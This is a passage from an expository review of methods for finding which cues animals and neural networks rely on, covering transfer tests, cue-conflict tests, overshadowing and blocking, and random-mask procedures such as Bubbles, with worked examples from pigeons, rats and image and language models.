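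Training on more pictures also improves transfer in a related task, judging whether two pictures are the same or different. Pusch, Clark and colleagues (2022), in *Visual categories and concepts in the avian brain*, describe pigeons that trained each day on 152 pairs drawn from 232 pictures and then succeeded with new pictures, while pigeons trained on a much smaller set did not. Daniel (2012), in *Oddity-from-Sample Abstract-Concept Learning by Pigeons*, interprets such results as a shift from the features of particular items to the relationship between them. The shift is gradual in Clark's nutcrackers, a North American bird. *Concept learning set-size functions for Clark's nutcrackers* (2016) reports that their accuracy on new pictures rose by about the same amount with each doubling of the training set, from 8 up to 1,024 pictures. Nutcrackers showed some transfer after training on only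 eight pictures, unlike pigeons and two species of monkey.

However, no number of examples guarantees that a learner will pick up a rule. Bruner and colleagues' monkeys split almost evenly between memorising and matching on the same 40 problems, and one monkey memorised 200 problems. Adding examples can make memorisation harder, but the experimenter still has to run the transfer test to find out whether the learner memorised them anyway.

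### Medical images and partial transfer

Levenson and colleagues gave pigeons three kinds of medical image to sort. In one task, the birds searched sections of mammograms for microcalcifications, tiny calcium deposits that can indicate cancer. In another, they had to tell benign lumps from malignant ones. The researchers rewarded every choice on new images and showed each image only once a day, so the first day's results come entirely from images the birds were seeing for the first time.

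| Task | Familiar images | New images, first day |
|---|---|---|
| Benign or malignant breast tissue | 87% | 85% |
| Microcalcifications present or absent | 83% | 69% |
| Benign or malignant lumps | 71% | 50% |

The pigeons classified new images of breast tissue almost as well as the ones they had trained on, but their training on lumps did not transfer to new images. Learning to classify the lumps had also taken them 80 days, compared with 15 for the first tissue images. Even the two best birds, which had reached about 80% accuracy in training, did no better than chance on new lumps. They had apparently memorised the 20 training images, although they had seen each one in six orientations.

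The microcalcification result is harder to interpret. Katz and colleagues warn that partial transfer can have several explanations. The pigeons might have used a general feature in some trials and guessed in the rest. If the feature gave them their usual 83% and guessing gave 50%, they would have to use it in a fraction p of trials, where

0.83p + 0.50(1 − p) = 0.69,

which gives p ≈ 0.58. But a score of 69% could equally come from birds that always compared a new image with the ones they remembered and found only a loose resemblance. Katz and colleagues therefore want accuracy on new examples to equal accuracy on familiar ones before they credit an animal with an abstract concept. That is a sensible standard for claiming that an animal has fully learned a rule, but too strict for ruling out pure memorisation, which only requires performance reliably above chance.

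### What the errors add

Two subjects with the same score can make very different mistakes, and the mistakes sometimes reveal which cue a subject is using. D'Amato and Van Sant trained monkeys to pick out pictures that contained people. The monkeys also succeeded with new pictures, but they often chose pictures without people when there was a patch of red in them. They had apparently been sorting by red patches rather than by a concept of a person, and the patches were a good enough guide to whether a picture contained a person.

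Levenson and colleagues examined their pigeons' errors in the same way. The benign image the birds found hardest contained densely packed cells that could look like a sheet of cancer at low magnification. One of the malignant images they often got wrong contained structures resembling healthy ducts and relatively few cells. These errors suggest that the density and arrangement of cells influenced the birds, but this is only a hypothesis because it rests on a few images picked out after the experiment. To test it, the experimenter would have to vary cell density deliberately.

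Comparing errors across subjects can also help reveal whether they rely on the same shortcut. Elliker and colleagues gave a second dog, a Border Collie, samples from the same donors as in the Labrador's second test. It scored 4 out of 16, the score expected from guessing. If both dogs had been following the same misleading smell, they should have chosen many of the same wrong samples, but their choices agreed no more often than expected by chance. The failure therefore gives no sign of a shared shortcut that the researchers could look for and remove.

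### A test of transitive inference

Rane and colleagues used transitive inference as a transfer test for GPT-4o, a 2024 model that OpenAI has since replaced with much stronger ones. In most versions, they prompted the model with neighbouring pairs from a series of seven items, told it which item in each pair was bigger, and asked it about every possible pair. In the last version, the model had to work out an order from feedback alone.

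| Version of the task | GPT-4o's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Short chains of three or four items | 100% |
| Seven animals, ranked by their real size | 97% |
| Seven random strings of characters | 92% |
| Seven animals, ranked in reverse | 78% |
| Seven words, ranked only by feedback | 40% |

The feedback version closely follows the procedure for animals. Rane and colleagues chose seven words with no natural order, assigned them a hidden order from A to G, and showed GPT-4o two neighbouring words at a time. A was correct against B, B against C, and so on. The model chose a word and was told "correct" or "incorrect". It saw each pair ten times and learned it within three to five trials. The researchers then tested it on new pairs such as B and F. They left out A, which had always been correct, and G, which had always been incorrect, because the model could have answered pairs containing either word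 without using the order. GPT-4o scored 40%, roughly what guessing would give.

GPT-4o made transitive inferences when the prompt stated the relations between items, but not when it had to discover them through feedback. With the relations stated, it got 92% right on random strings, whose order it could not have known beforehand. Rane and colleagues' conclusion that the model had no general ability to make transitive inferences is therefore too strong.

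There are at least two possible reasons for the failure. GPT-4o may have stored six separate answers, as Farrer's chimpanzees did. Or it may not have treated the words as a ranking, since B beating C and C beating D does not guarantee that B beats D. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, rock beats scissors and scissors beats paper, but paper beats rock. A useful control would be to state in the prompt that the words have a hidden order and leave the rest of the task unchanged. If accuracy rose sharply, the model had the rule but did not apply it without the hint. Monkeys and pigeons pass similar tests without a hint, so the failure is still informative, but it is evidence about when the model applies the rule as much as about whether it has one.

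In the easier versions, GPT-4o did better on pairs that were further apart in the list, so B against F was easier than B against D. Humans, pigeons and macaques show the same pattern. A subject that worked through the list one link at a time should find distant pairs harder, because they take more steps. The pattern fits better with a rough sense of where each item lies on a scale, although it does not prove that the model and the animals use the same mechanism.

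### Missing rule or awkward task

A subject can fail a transfer test because of the procedure as well as because of its own limits. Katz and colleagues list several animals, including pigeons, baboons and capuchin monkeys, that researchers once thought could not learn "same" and "different" but that later succeeded under other conditions. They argue that researchers should vary the training and the task before concluding that a species lacks an ability.

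Elliker and colleagues had to consider whether the reward procedure explained the Labrador's failure. In its first test, the handler rewarded every choice, so the dog might have abandoned a successful strategy after learning that any choice earned a reward. In the second test, a referee who knew the answers told the handler by telephone whether each choice was correct, and the handler rewarded only correct choices. The dog did just as badly, so the reward procedure is an unlikely explanation. But some of the control donors may have had undetected cancer, and the dogs may have needed more varied samples or different training. The experiment is therefore good evidence that these dogs had not learned to detect prostate cancer, though it provides little evidence about whether dogs can detect it.

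An experimenter who only wants to know what a trained model relies on can often stop there. If a cancer detector fails on new patients, its developers should not trust it, even if better training would have helped. The possibility that better training would have helped matters when someone wants to claim that a whole type of animal or network cannot learn the rule.

### Shortcuts that pass

A good score on new examples can also mislead, because a shortcut may work on them too. *Are There Differences in "Intelligence" Between Nonhuman Species?* describes pigeons that learned to match red and green and then did fairly well with yellow and blue, which seemed to show that they had learned a general idea of matching. But pigeons see yellow as similar to red and blue as similar to green, so they could treat the new colours as versions of the old ones.

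Levenson and colleagues found signs of a similar problem in their most successful task. The malignant tissue samples tended to be darker and higher in contrast than the benign ones, in both the familiar and the new images. Four other pigeons, trained on images with a single hue and roughly equal brightness, still scored above chance on new images, but significantly worse than the first group had with full colour. Colour and brightness had probably contributed to the first group's score of 85%, which the transfer test alone could not have shown.

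An experimenter can calculate how serious this risk is for any shortcut that can be measured. A subject that uses only the shortcut will score as well on the new examples as the shortcut does. If brightness alone correctly sorts 85% of a set of new tissue images, a pigeon that scores 85% on them might be using only brightness. If brightness correctly sorts only 60% of them, a reliable score of 85% shows that the pigeon is using something else as well.

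Testing a network on examples held back from the same collection is a transfer test in which q is usually as high as it was in training. Such a test can expose a network that has memorised its training images, but a network that recognises the hospital instead of the pneumonia will pass. To catch it, developers need new examples on which the hospital and the disease point to different answers.

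## Tests in which two cues disagree

In a cue-conflict test, the experimenter trains the subject on examples in which two cues agree, then tests it on examples in which they call for different answers. For example, a pneumonia detector might be tested on an X-ray of a healthy patient from a hospital where pneumonia is common. A detector that recognises the hospital will report pneumonia, while one that uses the lungs will not. Because both cues remain in the stimulus, the test measures which cue the subject prefers, not how much it relies on either.

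### Pigeons with one reliable feature

In *Focused and distributed*, Castro, Albrecht-Buehler and Wasserman (2026) trained six pigeons to sort patterns of five coloured circles into two categories. One circle always had the right colour for its category. Each of the other four had the right colour in three of the four training patterns and the other category's colour in the fourth. A bird could therefore sort every pattern correctly by using the reliable circle or by going with the majority of the other four, because in each pattern three of those four were right. Before each choice the bird had to peck the pattern several times, anywhere on it, and a touchscreen recorded the location of each peck.

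All six birds reached 90% accuracy. The researchers then mixed probe trials with ordinary ones over 12 sessions and gave food for any choice on the probes. In the conflict patterns, the reliable circle had one category's colour and three of the remaining circles had the other category's colours.

| Pattern | Choices that matched the category |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training patterns | 93.4% |
| One of the less reliable circles missing | 86.3% |
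| Reliable circle alone | 79.9% |
| Less reliable circles alone | 58.3% |
| Conflict | 76.4% followed the reliable circle |

Removing the reliable circle lowered the birds' accuracy by 35 percentage points, while removing all the others lowered it by about 14. The birds also favored the reliable circle in the conflict trials, following it about three-quarters of the time on average, though very few individual birds were close to that average.

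| Pigeon | Days to reach 90% | Pecks at the reliable circle | Conflict choices that followed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56Y | 5 | 90% by the fourth session | 94% |
| 30Y | 5 | 25–30% late in training | 85% |
| 56B | 17 | Never above 20% in training | 53% |
| 17R | 36 | None | 36% |

When the cues conflicted, pigeons 37W and 48W directed 61% and 85% of their final pecks at the reliable circle. Pigeon 17R preferred the less reliable circles, although it had seen the reliable one predict the answer for more than a month. Reporting only the group average would have hidden this difference, and averaging over several training runs of a network could hide a similar one.

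A conflict score near 50% is especially hard to interpret. Pigeon 56B might have been guessing, or it might have used both kinds of circle about equally. The bird scored 73% on trials with the reliable circle alone, so it knew what that circle meant but often followed the other circles when the two kinds disagreed.

Castro and colleagues conclude that the pecks match the choices closely and are a good measure of attention. This holds for most of the birds. But pigeon 30Y aimed only about a quarter of its pecks at the reliable circle and still followed that circle in 85% of conflicts, so pecks can't replace the conflict test.

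The probes may also have changed some birds' behavior. Pigeons 37W and 48W began pecking the reliable circle only after the researchers gave them a first set of probes partway through training, perhaps because some probes contained nothing else to look at.

### Training a network on cues that all agree

The pigeons' circles differed in reliability, but in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) made every cue equally reliable, so any preference had to come from the network. They based the design on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which a person has to work out the rule for sorting cards and then switch to a different one.

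Suppose there are three colours and three shapes. The network trains only on red circles (label 1), green squares (label 2) and blue triangles (label 3). In a grid of all nine combinations, these three lie along the diagonal, so Scimeca and colleagues call them the diagonal training set. The table shows the answers of a network that uses only colour.

| | Circle | Square | Triangle |
|---|---|---|---|
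| Red | 1 (trained) | 1 | 1 |
| Green | 2 | 2 (trained) | 2 |
| Blue | 3 | 3 | 3 (trained) |

The researchers score these answers once for each cue. With K cues that each take L values, the unbiased accuracy for cue k is

acc_k = (1 / L^K) × Σ Pr(the network's answer is i_k),

where the sum runs over all L^K combinations and i_k is the label that cue k gives to each one. Here L = 3 and K = 2, so there are nine combinations. The network's answer matches the colour in all nine, which gives 100% for colour. It matches the shape only in the three trained combinations, which gives 3/9, or 33.3%, for shape.

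The two scores together give more information than a single preference figure. A network that followed colour in half of the six untrained combinations and shape in the other half would score 66.7% for both. A network that chose the label matching neither cue in all six would score 33.3% for both, and these low scores would show that neither cue explained its answers.

Scimeca and colleagues trained three kinds of network on simple coloured shapes that also varied in size and orientation. All three relied most on colour, which had an unbiased accuracy near 100%. In two of them, the other cues stayed at 33.3%, the lowest score that a network using only colour can get. The third, a convolutional network called ResNet20, also made some use of size, shape and orientation. The ranking of the cues hardly changed over ten runs with different starting weights.

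The researchers explain the order by the simplicity of each cue. They measured how large a network had to be to learn the labels from one cue: about 1,200 parameters for colour, 4,600 for size, 17,600 for shape and more than 273,000 for orientation. They argue that random weights are more likely to produce a simple function than a complicated one, so training is more likely to find a solution that uses a simple cue.

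They then repeated the test with photographs of faces, using age, gender and ethnicity as cues with two values each. The networks tended to follow ethnicity most, then gender, then age. A developer who trained a network to predict age on a dataset in which age and ethnicity were correlated could therefore get one that mostly sorted people by ethnicity.

The networks got 100% on faces in which all three cues agreed, but no single cue fully accounted for their answers when the cues disagreed. Scimeca and colleagues suspect that the networks used another, unlabelled cue, but a combination of the labelled cues could produce the same pattern. A network that took a majority vote of age, gender and ethnicity would be right whenever all three agreed, and it would match each of them in six of the eight combinations, giving a score of 75% for every cue. To separate the two explanations, the researchers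 would have to check whether the networks' answers varied between faces with the same labels.

### Overshadowing

When the researchers left colour out of the shapes, networks used size instead, and when they left ethnicity out of the faces, networks used gender. So the networks could learn from size and gender, but had made little use of them because a stronger cue was present. Psychologists call this overshadowing. Ivan Pavlov found it in dogs he trained with a strong and a weak signal together. The dogs later failed to respond to the weak signal alone, although dogs trained with only the weak signal could learn to respond to it.

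Kamin, in *Predictability, Surprise, Attention, and Conditioning*, points out that some of Pavlov's dogs had already learned the strong signal in earlier experiments, which could explain the result. Leon Kamin, a psychologist at McMaster University, therefore used rats with no such history. The rats pressed a bar for food, and from time to time a signal lasting three minutes ended in a shock. A rat that had learned to fear the signal pressed less while it lasted. Kamin measured this with the suppression ratio

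presses during the signal / (presses during the signal + presses in the three minutes before it),

which is 0.50 if the signal has no effect and 0 if the rat stops pressing completely.

When Kamin trained rats with a light and an 80-decibel noise together, they learned to fear both. When the noise was only 50 decibels, they learned almost nothing about it. Their suppression ratio for the noise alone was 0.45, according to *Strawman argument characterises critique of Kamin blocking effect* (Seraganian, 2022). Rats did learn to fear the quiet noise when Kamin trained them with it by itself.

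That last control distinguishes an overshadowed cue from one the subject cannot use at all. *Teaching deep networks to see shape* describes an equivalent control for networks. Networks that had favoured colour and texture in simple images could learn to classify by shape when the researchers trained them on plain grey figures, such as the letters L and T. Their preference for colour and texture was therefore evidence of a shortcut rather than an inability to use shape.

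A network can also rely on an easy cue over a more reliable one. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish how well a feature predicts the answer from how easily a network can extract it, which they call availability. They generated data from two hidden features, a core feature that predicted the label 90% of the time and a shortcut that predicted it no more often than that. They could make the shortcut more available by giving it a larger share of the input signal. They then compared each network's decisions with those of a statistically ideal classifier, because some use of a less reliable feature can be sensible.

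Networks relied more on the more available feature when the two were equally predictive, and if the shortcut was available enough, they relied more on it even when it was less predictive. This bias was stronger in deeper networks and small in linear models, which only add up weighted inputs. In pictures of a circle and a square whose colours carried the two features, the image network ResNet-18 likewise relied more on the larger object's colour, even when that colour was less predictive.

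Wolff and Wolff (2022), in *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers*, found that size mattered more than the type of cue. They trained ResNet-18 on pairs of features, such as a blue circle and a plus sign, and then put features from different classes in one picture. The networks usually favoured the feature that covered more pixels, whether it was a colour, shape or texture. When they swapped the sizes of the largest and smallest features, the preferences reversed. This doesn't contradict the colour preference that Scimeca and colleagues found, because Scimeca and colleagues equalised how well the cues predicted the label but not how easy they were to extract. But it does mean that a preference for colour depends on the pictures used as well as on the networks.

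### Blocking

Overshadowing happens when a subject is trained on both cues together from the start, whereas in blocking the subject has already learned one of them. Kamin trained one group of rats with a noise alone and then with the noise and a light together. A second group received only the combination, and a third received only the noise. He then tested all three groups with the light alone.

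| Noise trials | Noise-and-light trials | Suppression ratio for the light |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 8 | 0.45 |
| None | 8 | 0.05 |
| 24 | None | 0.44 |

Eight trials that paired a noise and a light with a shock were enough to make inexperienced rats fear the light. After the same eight trials, rats that already feared the noise were no more afraid of the light than rats that had never seen it paired with a shock.

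Kamin's data ruled out his first explanation, that the rats might not have noticed the light. On the first trial with the light added, the typical suppression ratio rose from 0.02 to 0.15, so the rats noticed that something had changed. When he stopped giving shocks with the noise and light together, rats quickly learned that the light meant safety. They could use the light when it gave them new information, but learned nothing from it when the noise already predicted the shock.

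The psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner turned this idea into a formula in 1972. In a simple form, on each trial the strength V of every signal present changes by

ΔV = α(1 − total strength of all signals present),

where α is the learning rate and 1 is the strength that fully predicts the shock. After p trials with the noise alone, the noise has a strength of 1 − (1 − α)^p. With α = 0.3 and p = 8, that is 0.942, so only 0.058 remains to be learned when the light appears. In rats without the earlier training, the full 1 remains. The light therefore gains only 5.8% as much strength as it would have done without blocking.

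In *Attention as Conditioning*, Qiao (2025) shows that the Rescorla–Wagner formula also describes a component of some language models. An attention layer lets a model retrieve information from earlier in its prompt. Standard softmax attention keeps every earlier item and looks up the most similar ones. A variant called DeltaNet keeps a single running memory and changes it in proportion to its prediction error, exactly as in the formula. Qiao trained small models of both kinds to learn associations within a prompt, then tested them with the blocking procedure, which was not part of their training. On a score where zero means no blocking, one-layer DeltaNet models scored 0.259 and softmax models 0.006.

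Some networks show blocking and others do not, depending on how they store what they have just seen. *Stimulus-to-Stimulus Learning in RNNs with Cortical Inductive Biases* (2024) reports both blocking and overshadowing in a brain-inspired network that also learns from surprise. Neither experiment concerns the slow training that sets a large model's weights. That training also works by reducing error, and for a network with a single linear layer it follows the Rescorla–Wagner formula. It is therefore reasonable to expect a model that learns a shortcut early to learn less about the intended cue later, but the evidence from Qiao's prompts does not establish this for deep networks.

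If a shortcut does block learning about another cue, removing the shortcut afterwards may not be enough. Kamin found that when rats lost their fear of the noise after the combined training, they still did not fear the light. Qiao derives a related result for training in the opposite order. If a DeltaNet memory is trained on two unrelated cues together and then on only one of them, with the same outcome, its response to the absent cue stays at 0.5. A memory that refitted all its past data exactly would reduce that response towards zero. A developer who continued training on examples without the shortcut could therefore leave the shortcut intact. Examples in which the shortcut leads to the wrong answer would produce an error that training could correct.

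Psychologists disagree about how robust blocking is in animals. Maes and colleagues reported 15 experiments on rats and mice that failed to find it. Seraganian replied that the experiments were poorly suited to producing it. In ten of them, both signals were sounds, so the animals could have confused them. In three, the control animals had learned little or nothing about the added signal, so there was little or no learning to block. The last criticism is convincing, but Maes and colleagues had already reanalysed the other 12 experiments and still found no blocking. Other laboratories have found blocking for decades, so it is probably real, but it seems to need two signals that are clearly distinct and about equally easy to learn.

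### The dispute over texture

Geirhos and colleagues published the best-known conflict test for networks in 2019. They made 1,280 images, in 16 categories, that combined the shape of one kind of object with the texture of another. To make them, they used style transfer, in which a network repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another. People mostly named the object that matched the shape, while convolutional networks trained on ImageNet mostly named the one that matched the texture. Many researchers concluded that these networks had a texture bias, and the images became a standard test.

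In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, which also reports the suppression tests with shuffled and filtered photographs, Burgert and colleagues make three criticisms of the 2019 experiment. First, the "texture" also carried colour and pieces of outline from its source. Second, style transfer spread the texture over the whole picture, while the shape occupied only part of it. Third, the human participants answered by clicking on icons that showed each object's silhouette, which may have biased them towards shape when they were unsure.

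Wolff and Wolff had already tested the effect of the background. They altered the original images, kept the same standard ResNet-50, and measured its preference again. The table gives their preference score, the share of shape answers among all answers that matched either cue. The last three columns convert this score into shares of all the images, using Wolff and Wolff's figures for how often the network matched either cue.

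| Images | Preference for shape | Shape answers | Texture answers | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 21.4% | 14% | 52% | 34% |
| White background | 66.3% | 44% | 22% | 34% |
| White background, object at 50% size | 87.7% | 50% | 7% | 43% |
| White background, object at 25% size | 89.1% | 38% | 5% | 57% |

Replacing the background with white turned a network's strong preference for texture into a preference for shape, without any change to its weights. Because a white background removes texture, this is strong evidence that the original score depended on how much texture the images contained. It does not establish that 66.3% is the correct figure, since a white background also gives the object a clean outline, which may make its shape easier to recognise than in an ordinary photograph.

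The 2019 result can be partly defended because people saw the same texture-filled backgrounds as the networks and still followed shape. The imbalance in the images therefore cannot by itself explain why people and networks differed, although the silhouette icons may explain some of the difference. The experiment is evidence that the networks gave texture more weight than people did, but it is weaker evidence that they relied mainly on texture.

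Geirhos and colleagues also had a practical reason for using style transfer. According to *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, they had considered purer stimuli such as sketches, but ordinary convolutional networks struggled with images so unlike photographs. Style transfer was a compromise that kept the images closer to what the networks had seen in training.

### Why a preference score can mislead

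The last two rows of the table show a problem with the score. Shrinking the object from 50% to 25% raised the network's preference for shape slightly, from 87.7% to 89.1%, even though the network recognised fewer shapes, 38% instead of 50%. The preference rose only because texture answers fell by a larger proportion.

Kim, Lee and colleagues, who wrote *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, illustrate the same problem with two imaginary models. One names the shape in 8% of the images and the texture in 2%. The other names the shape in 80% and the texture in 20%. Their scores are

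8 / (8 + 2) = 0.8 and 80 / (80 + 20) = 0.8.

Both models give the shape answer four times as often as the answer for the other cue, but the first makes almost no use of either cue. For 90% of the images, its answer matches neither cue, and the score excludes those answers.

Limiting the answers a network can give also changes the result. A network trained on ImageNet chooses among 1,000 labels, but researchers usually count only the categories used in the test. If a network's first choice is "rabbit" and its second is "cat", removing "rabbit" from the list makes the network appear to have recognised a cat. Kim and colleagues report that convolutional networks named the shape in 4% of the 2019 images and the texture in 21% when all labels were available, compared with 20% and 30% with the shorter list. Applying the preference formula to these averages gives a shape preference of 16% with all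 labels and 40% with the shorter list, for the same networks and images.

People also often couldn't tell which texture the 2019 images were supposed to show. Kim and colleagues showed 88 people pictures from the 2019 set and from a new set the researchers had made, and asked them to identify either the shape or the texture. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 when everyone gives the same answer and 0 when people agree no more often than expected by chance. Agreement on the 2019 images was 0.73 for shape but only 0.29 for texture. On the new images, it was 0.98 for shape and 0.80 for texture.

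The new set contains 6,000 images in 20 categories. Ten categories, such as clocks and hourglasses, have distinctive shapes, and ten, such as strawberries and brain coral, have distinctive textures. Kim and colleagues made images that isolate one cue as far as possible, then checked them by eye. Convolutional networks correctly labeled 46% of the shape images and 63% of the texture images when choosing from all the labels.

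Their scoring also gives partial credit. If the correct label is a network's first choice, the image scores 1; if it is second, 1/2; if it is hundredth, 1/100. The average over the shape images is the network's sensitivity to shape, and the average over the texture images is its sensitivity to texture. The preference for shape is still a ratio,

shape sensitivity / (shape sensitivity + texture sensitivity),

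but researchers report the two sensitivities beside it, so a model that hardly recognises either cue can no longer pass for one that recognises both. On this measure, an ordinary ResNet-50 has a texture preference of 0.49, or almost none. On the 2019 images it was 0.77.

Measuring the sensitivities separately is a clear improvement. Researchers sometimes store a network's weights with less precision to save memory. The new images showed that networks became worse at recognising both shape and texture as precision was reduced, whereas the 2019 images showed only a growing preference for shape, which could be mistaken for an improvement.

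But the new set no longer contains conflicts, because each picture shows either a pure shape or a pure texture. The procedure corresponds to the pigeons' trials with one kind of circle alone, which can't predict the outcome of a conflict. Pigeon 56B scored 73% with the reliable circle alone but followed it in only 53% of conflicts. The shape and texture images also come from different categories, such as clocks and strawberries, so a difference in scores may partly reflect how hard each category is to recognise.

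Kim and colleagues also validated their set partly by checking whether its results matched their expectations. For instance, they expected training on distorted textures to increase the preference for shape, and they treated the increase measured with the new set as evidence in the set's favour. Agreement with a reasonable expectation is some support, but testing the method on networks whose preferred cue was already known would be more convincing. A researcher could produce such a network by starting with the diagonal training set and adding examples in which only one cue gives the right label, so that the network learns to follow that cue.

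### A conflict test for language

Conflicts are easier to build in text, where a small change in wording can reverse the meaning and leave almost every word in place. HANS, a test set that McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen published in 2019, uses such changes to test inference. A model reads two sentences and decides whether the second must be true if the first is. In ordinary training data, the answer is usually yes when all the words of the second sentence also appear in the first, so a model can do well by comparing words and paying little attention to grammar.

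The sentence "The judge was thanked by the lawyer" contains all the words of "The judge thanked the lawyer" but does not imply it. When asked whether the first sentence implies the second, a model that relies on shared words will answer yes, and one that relies on the grammar will answer no. The HANS dataset contains pairs like this one, along with pairs in which the words overlap and the first sentence does imply the second. Without the second kind, a model could get a perfect score by always answering no. Language models of the time that did well on ordinary inference tests usually answered yes to both kinds.

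A high score on HANS is weaker evidence now than it was in 2019. The test has been public for seven years, so a current language model has probably trained on it. The model might handle HANS's sentence patterns correctly and still use shared words as a shortcut when it compares, say, two clauses of a contract. To find out, developers would have to write new examples in which the two cues disagree, using the kind of text the model will work with.

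### From conflicts to ordinary use

The share of conflicts in which a shortcut wins does not by itself tell a developer how many mistakes to expect. That also depends on how often the shortcut points to the wrong answer in ordinary use. If it does so in a fraction c of cases, and the network follows it in a fraction w of those, the shortcut causes errors in a fraction

c × w

of all cases. Suppose a pneumonia detector follows the hospital rather than the lungs in 90% of conflicts. Where the two disagree in 1% of scans, the shortcut causes errors in 0.9% of scans, which a developer might not notice. At a new hospital where they disagree in 30% of scans, it causes errors in 27%.

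This calculation assumes that w is the same in the test and in use, but the experiment with white backgrounds shows that this assumption can easily fail. Changing the amount of each cue in a conflict image may change which cue the model follows. The most useful conflicts are therefore real or lightly edited cases, such as a scan from one hospital with another hospital's token pasted in, rather than images that would not occur outside a laboratory.

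The cue that loses in a conflict may still matter a great deal when the two cues agree. Pigeon 30Y followed the reliable circle in 85% of conflicts. It got more than 90% right on ordinary patterns, which had both kinds of circle, but only 83% when the reliable circle appeared alone and 60% when it was missing. Judging from the conflict trials alone, the other circles would have seemed hardly to matter. Castro and colleagues found that they did matter by including trials with each kind of cue alone, which an experimenter can add for a network with very little extra work.

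## Random masks and noise

Suppression and conflict tests both require the experimenter to choose a candidate cue first. An experimenter without a candidate can instead alter the stimulus at random many times and calculate which alterations went with which responses. The experimenter only has to decide beforehand what to vary, but that choice limits what the experiment can find. Hiding random patches of a photograph can reveal a cue anywhere in it, including one nobody had considered, but hiding patches of a maze's walls would not have revealed that rats were smelling the paint.

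### The Bubbles procedure

The psychologists Frédéric Gosselin and Philippe Schyns introduced the best-known method of this kind, Bubbles, in 2001. They covered pictures of faces with a mask that had small openings in random places, so that people could identify a face only when the openings revealed something useful. The procedure has four steps:

1. Draw a new random mask and show the picture through it.
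2. Record whether the response is correct.
3. After many trials, add up the masks from the correct trials and divide the result, point by point, by the sum of all the masks.
4. Test whether the value at each point differs from what chance would produce.

If a mask has the value 1 where it is open and 0 where it is closed, the third step gives

B = (sum of masks on correct trials) / (sum of masks on all trials),

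which at each point is the subject's accuracy on the trials in which that point was visible. Real openings usually have soft edges, with values between 0 and 1.

Suppose a pigeon sorts pictures that the experimenter has divided into quarters A, B, C and D. The experimenter uses each of the 16 possible masks 100 times, so each quarter is visible on half of the trials, independently of the others. When the bird can see A, it uses A and gets 90% right. When A is hidden but B is visible, it uses B and gets 80% right. When both are hidden, it guesses and gets 50% right.

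| Quarter | Trials in which it was visible | Correct responses in those trials | Bubbles value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 800 | 720 | 0.900 |
| B | 800 | 680 | 0.850 |
| C | 800 | 620 | 0.775 |
| D | 800 | 620 | 0.775 |

The bird's accuracy over all 1,600 trials is also 0.775, so seeing C or D made no difference.

For the fourth step, the experimenter can shuffle the labels "correct" and "incorrect" among the trials, recalculate the values, and repeat this thousands of times to see how much the values vary by chance. Here they would typically differ from 0.775 by about 0.01, so chance cannot explain the value for B. With only 160 trials they would differ by about 0.033, and B's lead of 0.075 would be much less convincing. A photograph has thousands of points instead of four. Accepting a 5% risk of a false positive at each point would mark about one in 20 of the irrelevant points as important,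 so a detailed map needs a stricter threshold.

### Pigeons, monkeys and rats behind masks

In *Applying bubbles to localize features that control pigeons' visual discrimination behavior* (2005), Gibson, Wasserman and colleagues trained pigeons to tell happy faces from neutral ones, or men from women. The birds used different parts of the face for the two tasks, and in each task these parts overlapped with the ones people had used in Gosselin and Schyns's experiment. This overlap does not show that pigeons and people see faces in the same way, because happy and neutral faces may differ mainly in a few places, and any subject that can do the task would then have to use some of them.

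Zoccolan describes an experiment in which two monkeys had to distinguish natural images. One of them relied on small patches of the background with little visible structure, rather than on the object in the foreground. Random masks are good at finding this kind of shortcut, because an experimenter choosing what to remove would probably have started with parts of the object.

Vermaercke and Op de Beeck used Bubbles on rats that had learned to choose a square over a triangle, much as Minini and Jeffery's rats had. The researchers put the same random mask over both shapes. The rats relied mostly on the lower part of the display, which agrees with Minini and Jeffery's conclusion. To find out how much useful information the rats ignored, the researchers calculated the map of an ideal observer, a program that makes the best possible use of everything in the pictures. The ideal map covered most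 of the shapes, and so did the map for people.

Vermaercke and Op de Beeck found that the rats still chose correctly in about 70% of the trials in which the mask happened to hide the lower part of the shapes. A map based on those trials alone showed a useful region near the top. A suppression test that covered the bottom of the shapes could have produced the same 70%, but it would not have located what the rats used instead. Because random masks hide many combinations of regions, the experimenter can answer this kind of follow-up question without running a new experiment.

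Alemi-Neissi, Zoccolan and colleagues found a richer strategy in rats that saw one object at a time. Each of the two objects had several rounded lobes and appeared at different sizes, positions and angles. One object had three lobes of similar size, and the rats usually relied on at least two of them. The other had one dominant lobe, which the rats relied on. Many rats used the same parts when the object moved or turned, so they weren't just watching one place on the screen. The rats' maps also closely resembled an ideal observer's.

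This consistency depended on the objects. In *Object similarity affects the perceptual strategy underlying invariant visual object recognition*, Rosselli, Alemi and colleagues (2015) repeated the experiment with two objects that looked more alike. The useful regions were smaller and more scattered than before, and they varied more between views and between rats. In *Accuracy of Rats in Discriminating Visual Objects*, Djurdjevic, Ansuini and colleagues (2018) found that rats with more complex perceptual strategies were more accurate.

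A subject can also use simple means to succeed at a task that sounds sophisticated. *Face categorization and behavioral templates in rats* reports that rats learned to categorise faces, generalised to new ones, and performed above chance even when the faces were upside down. Yet their Bubbles maps overlapped with a map based on pixel-by-pixel comparison of the pictures.

### Adding noise to the whole picture

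An older method leaves the picture intact and adds random noise, like the static on an old television. On each trial, the noise makes some points slightly brighter and others slightly darker. If a subject tends to answer "X" when the noise happens to brighten one corner, that corner must be influencing its answers. The resulting map of influence is called a classification image. For a task with two pictures, X and Y, the formula is

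C = (N_XX + N_YX) − (N_XY + N_YY),

where N_XY is the average noise on trials in which the picture was X and the subject answered "Y", and the other terms follow the same pattern. In other words, the experimenter takes the noise that went with the answer "X" and subtracts the noise that went with "Y".

The formula works best for a roughly linear observer. Such an observer multiplies the brightness of each point by a fixed weight, sums the results plus some random error, and answers "X" if the total is high enough. The set of weights is its template, T. Murray and Gold (2004), in *Troubles with bubbles*, explain that for this observer C is on average proportional to T, so the map fully describes how the observer combines the points.

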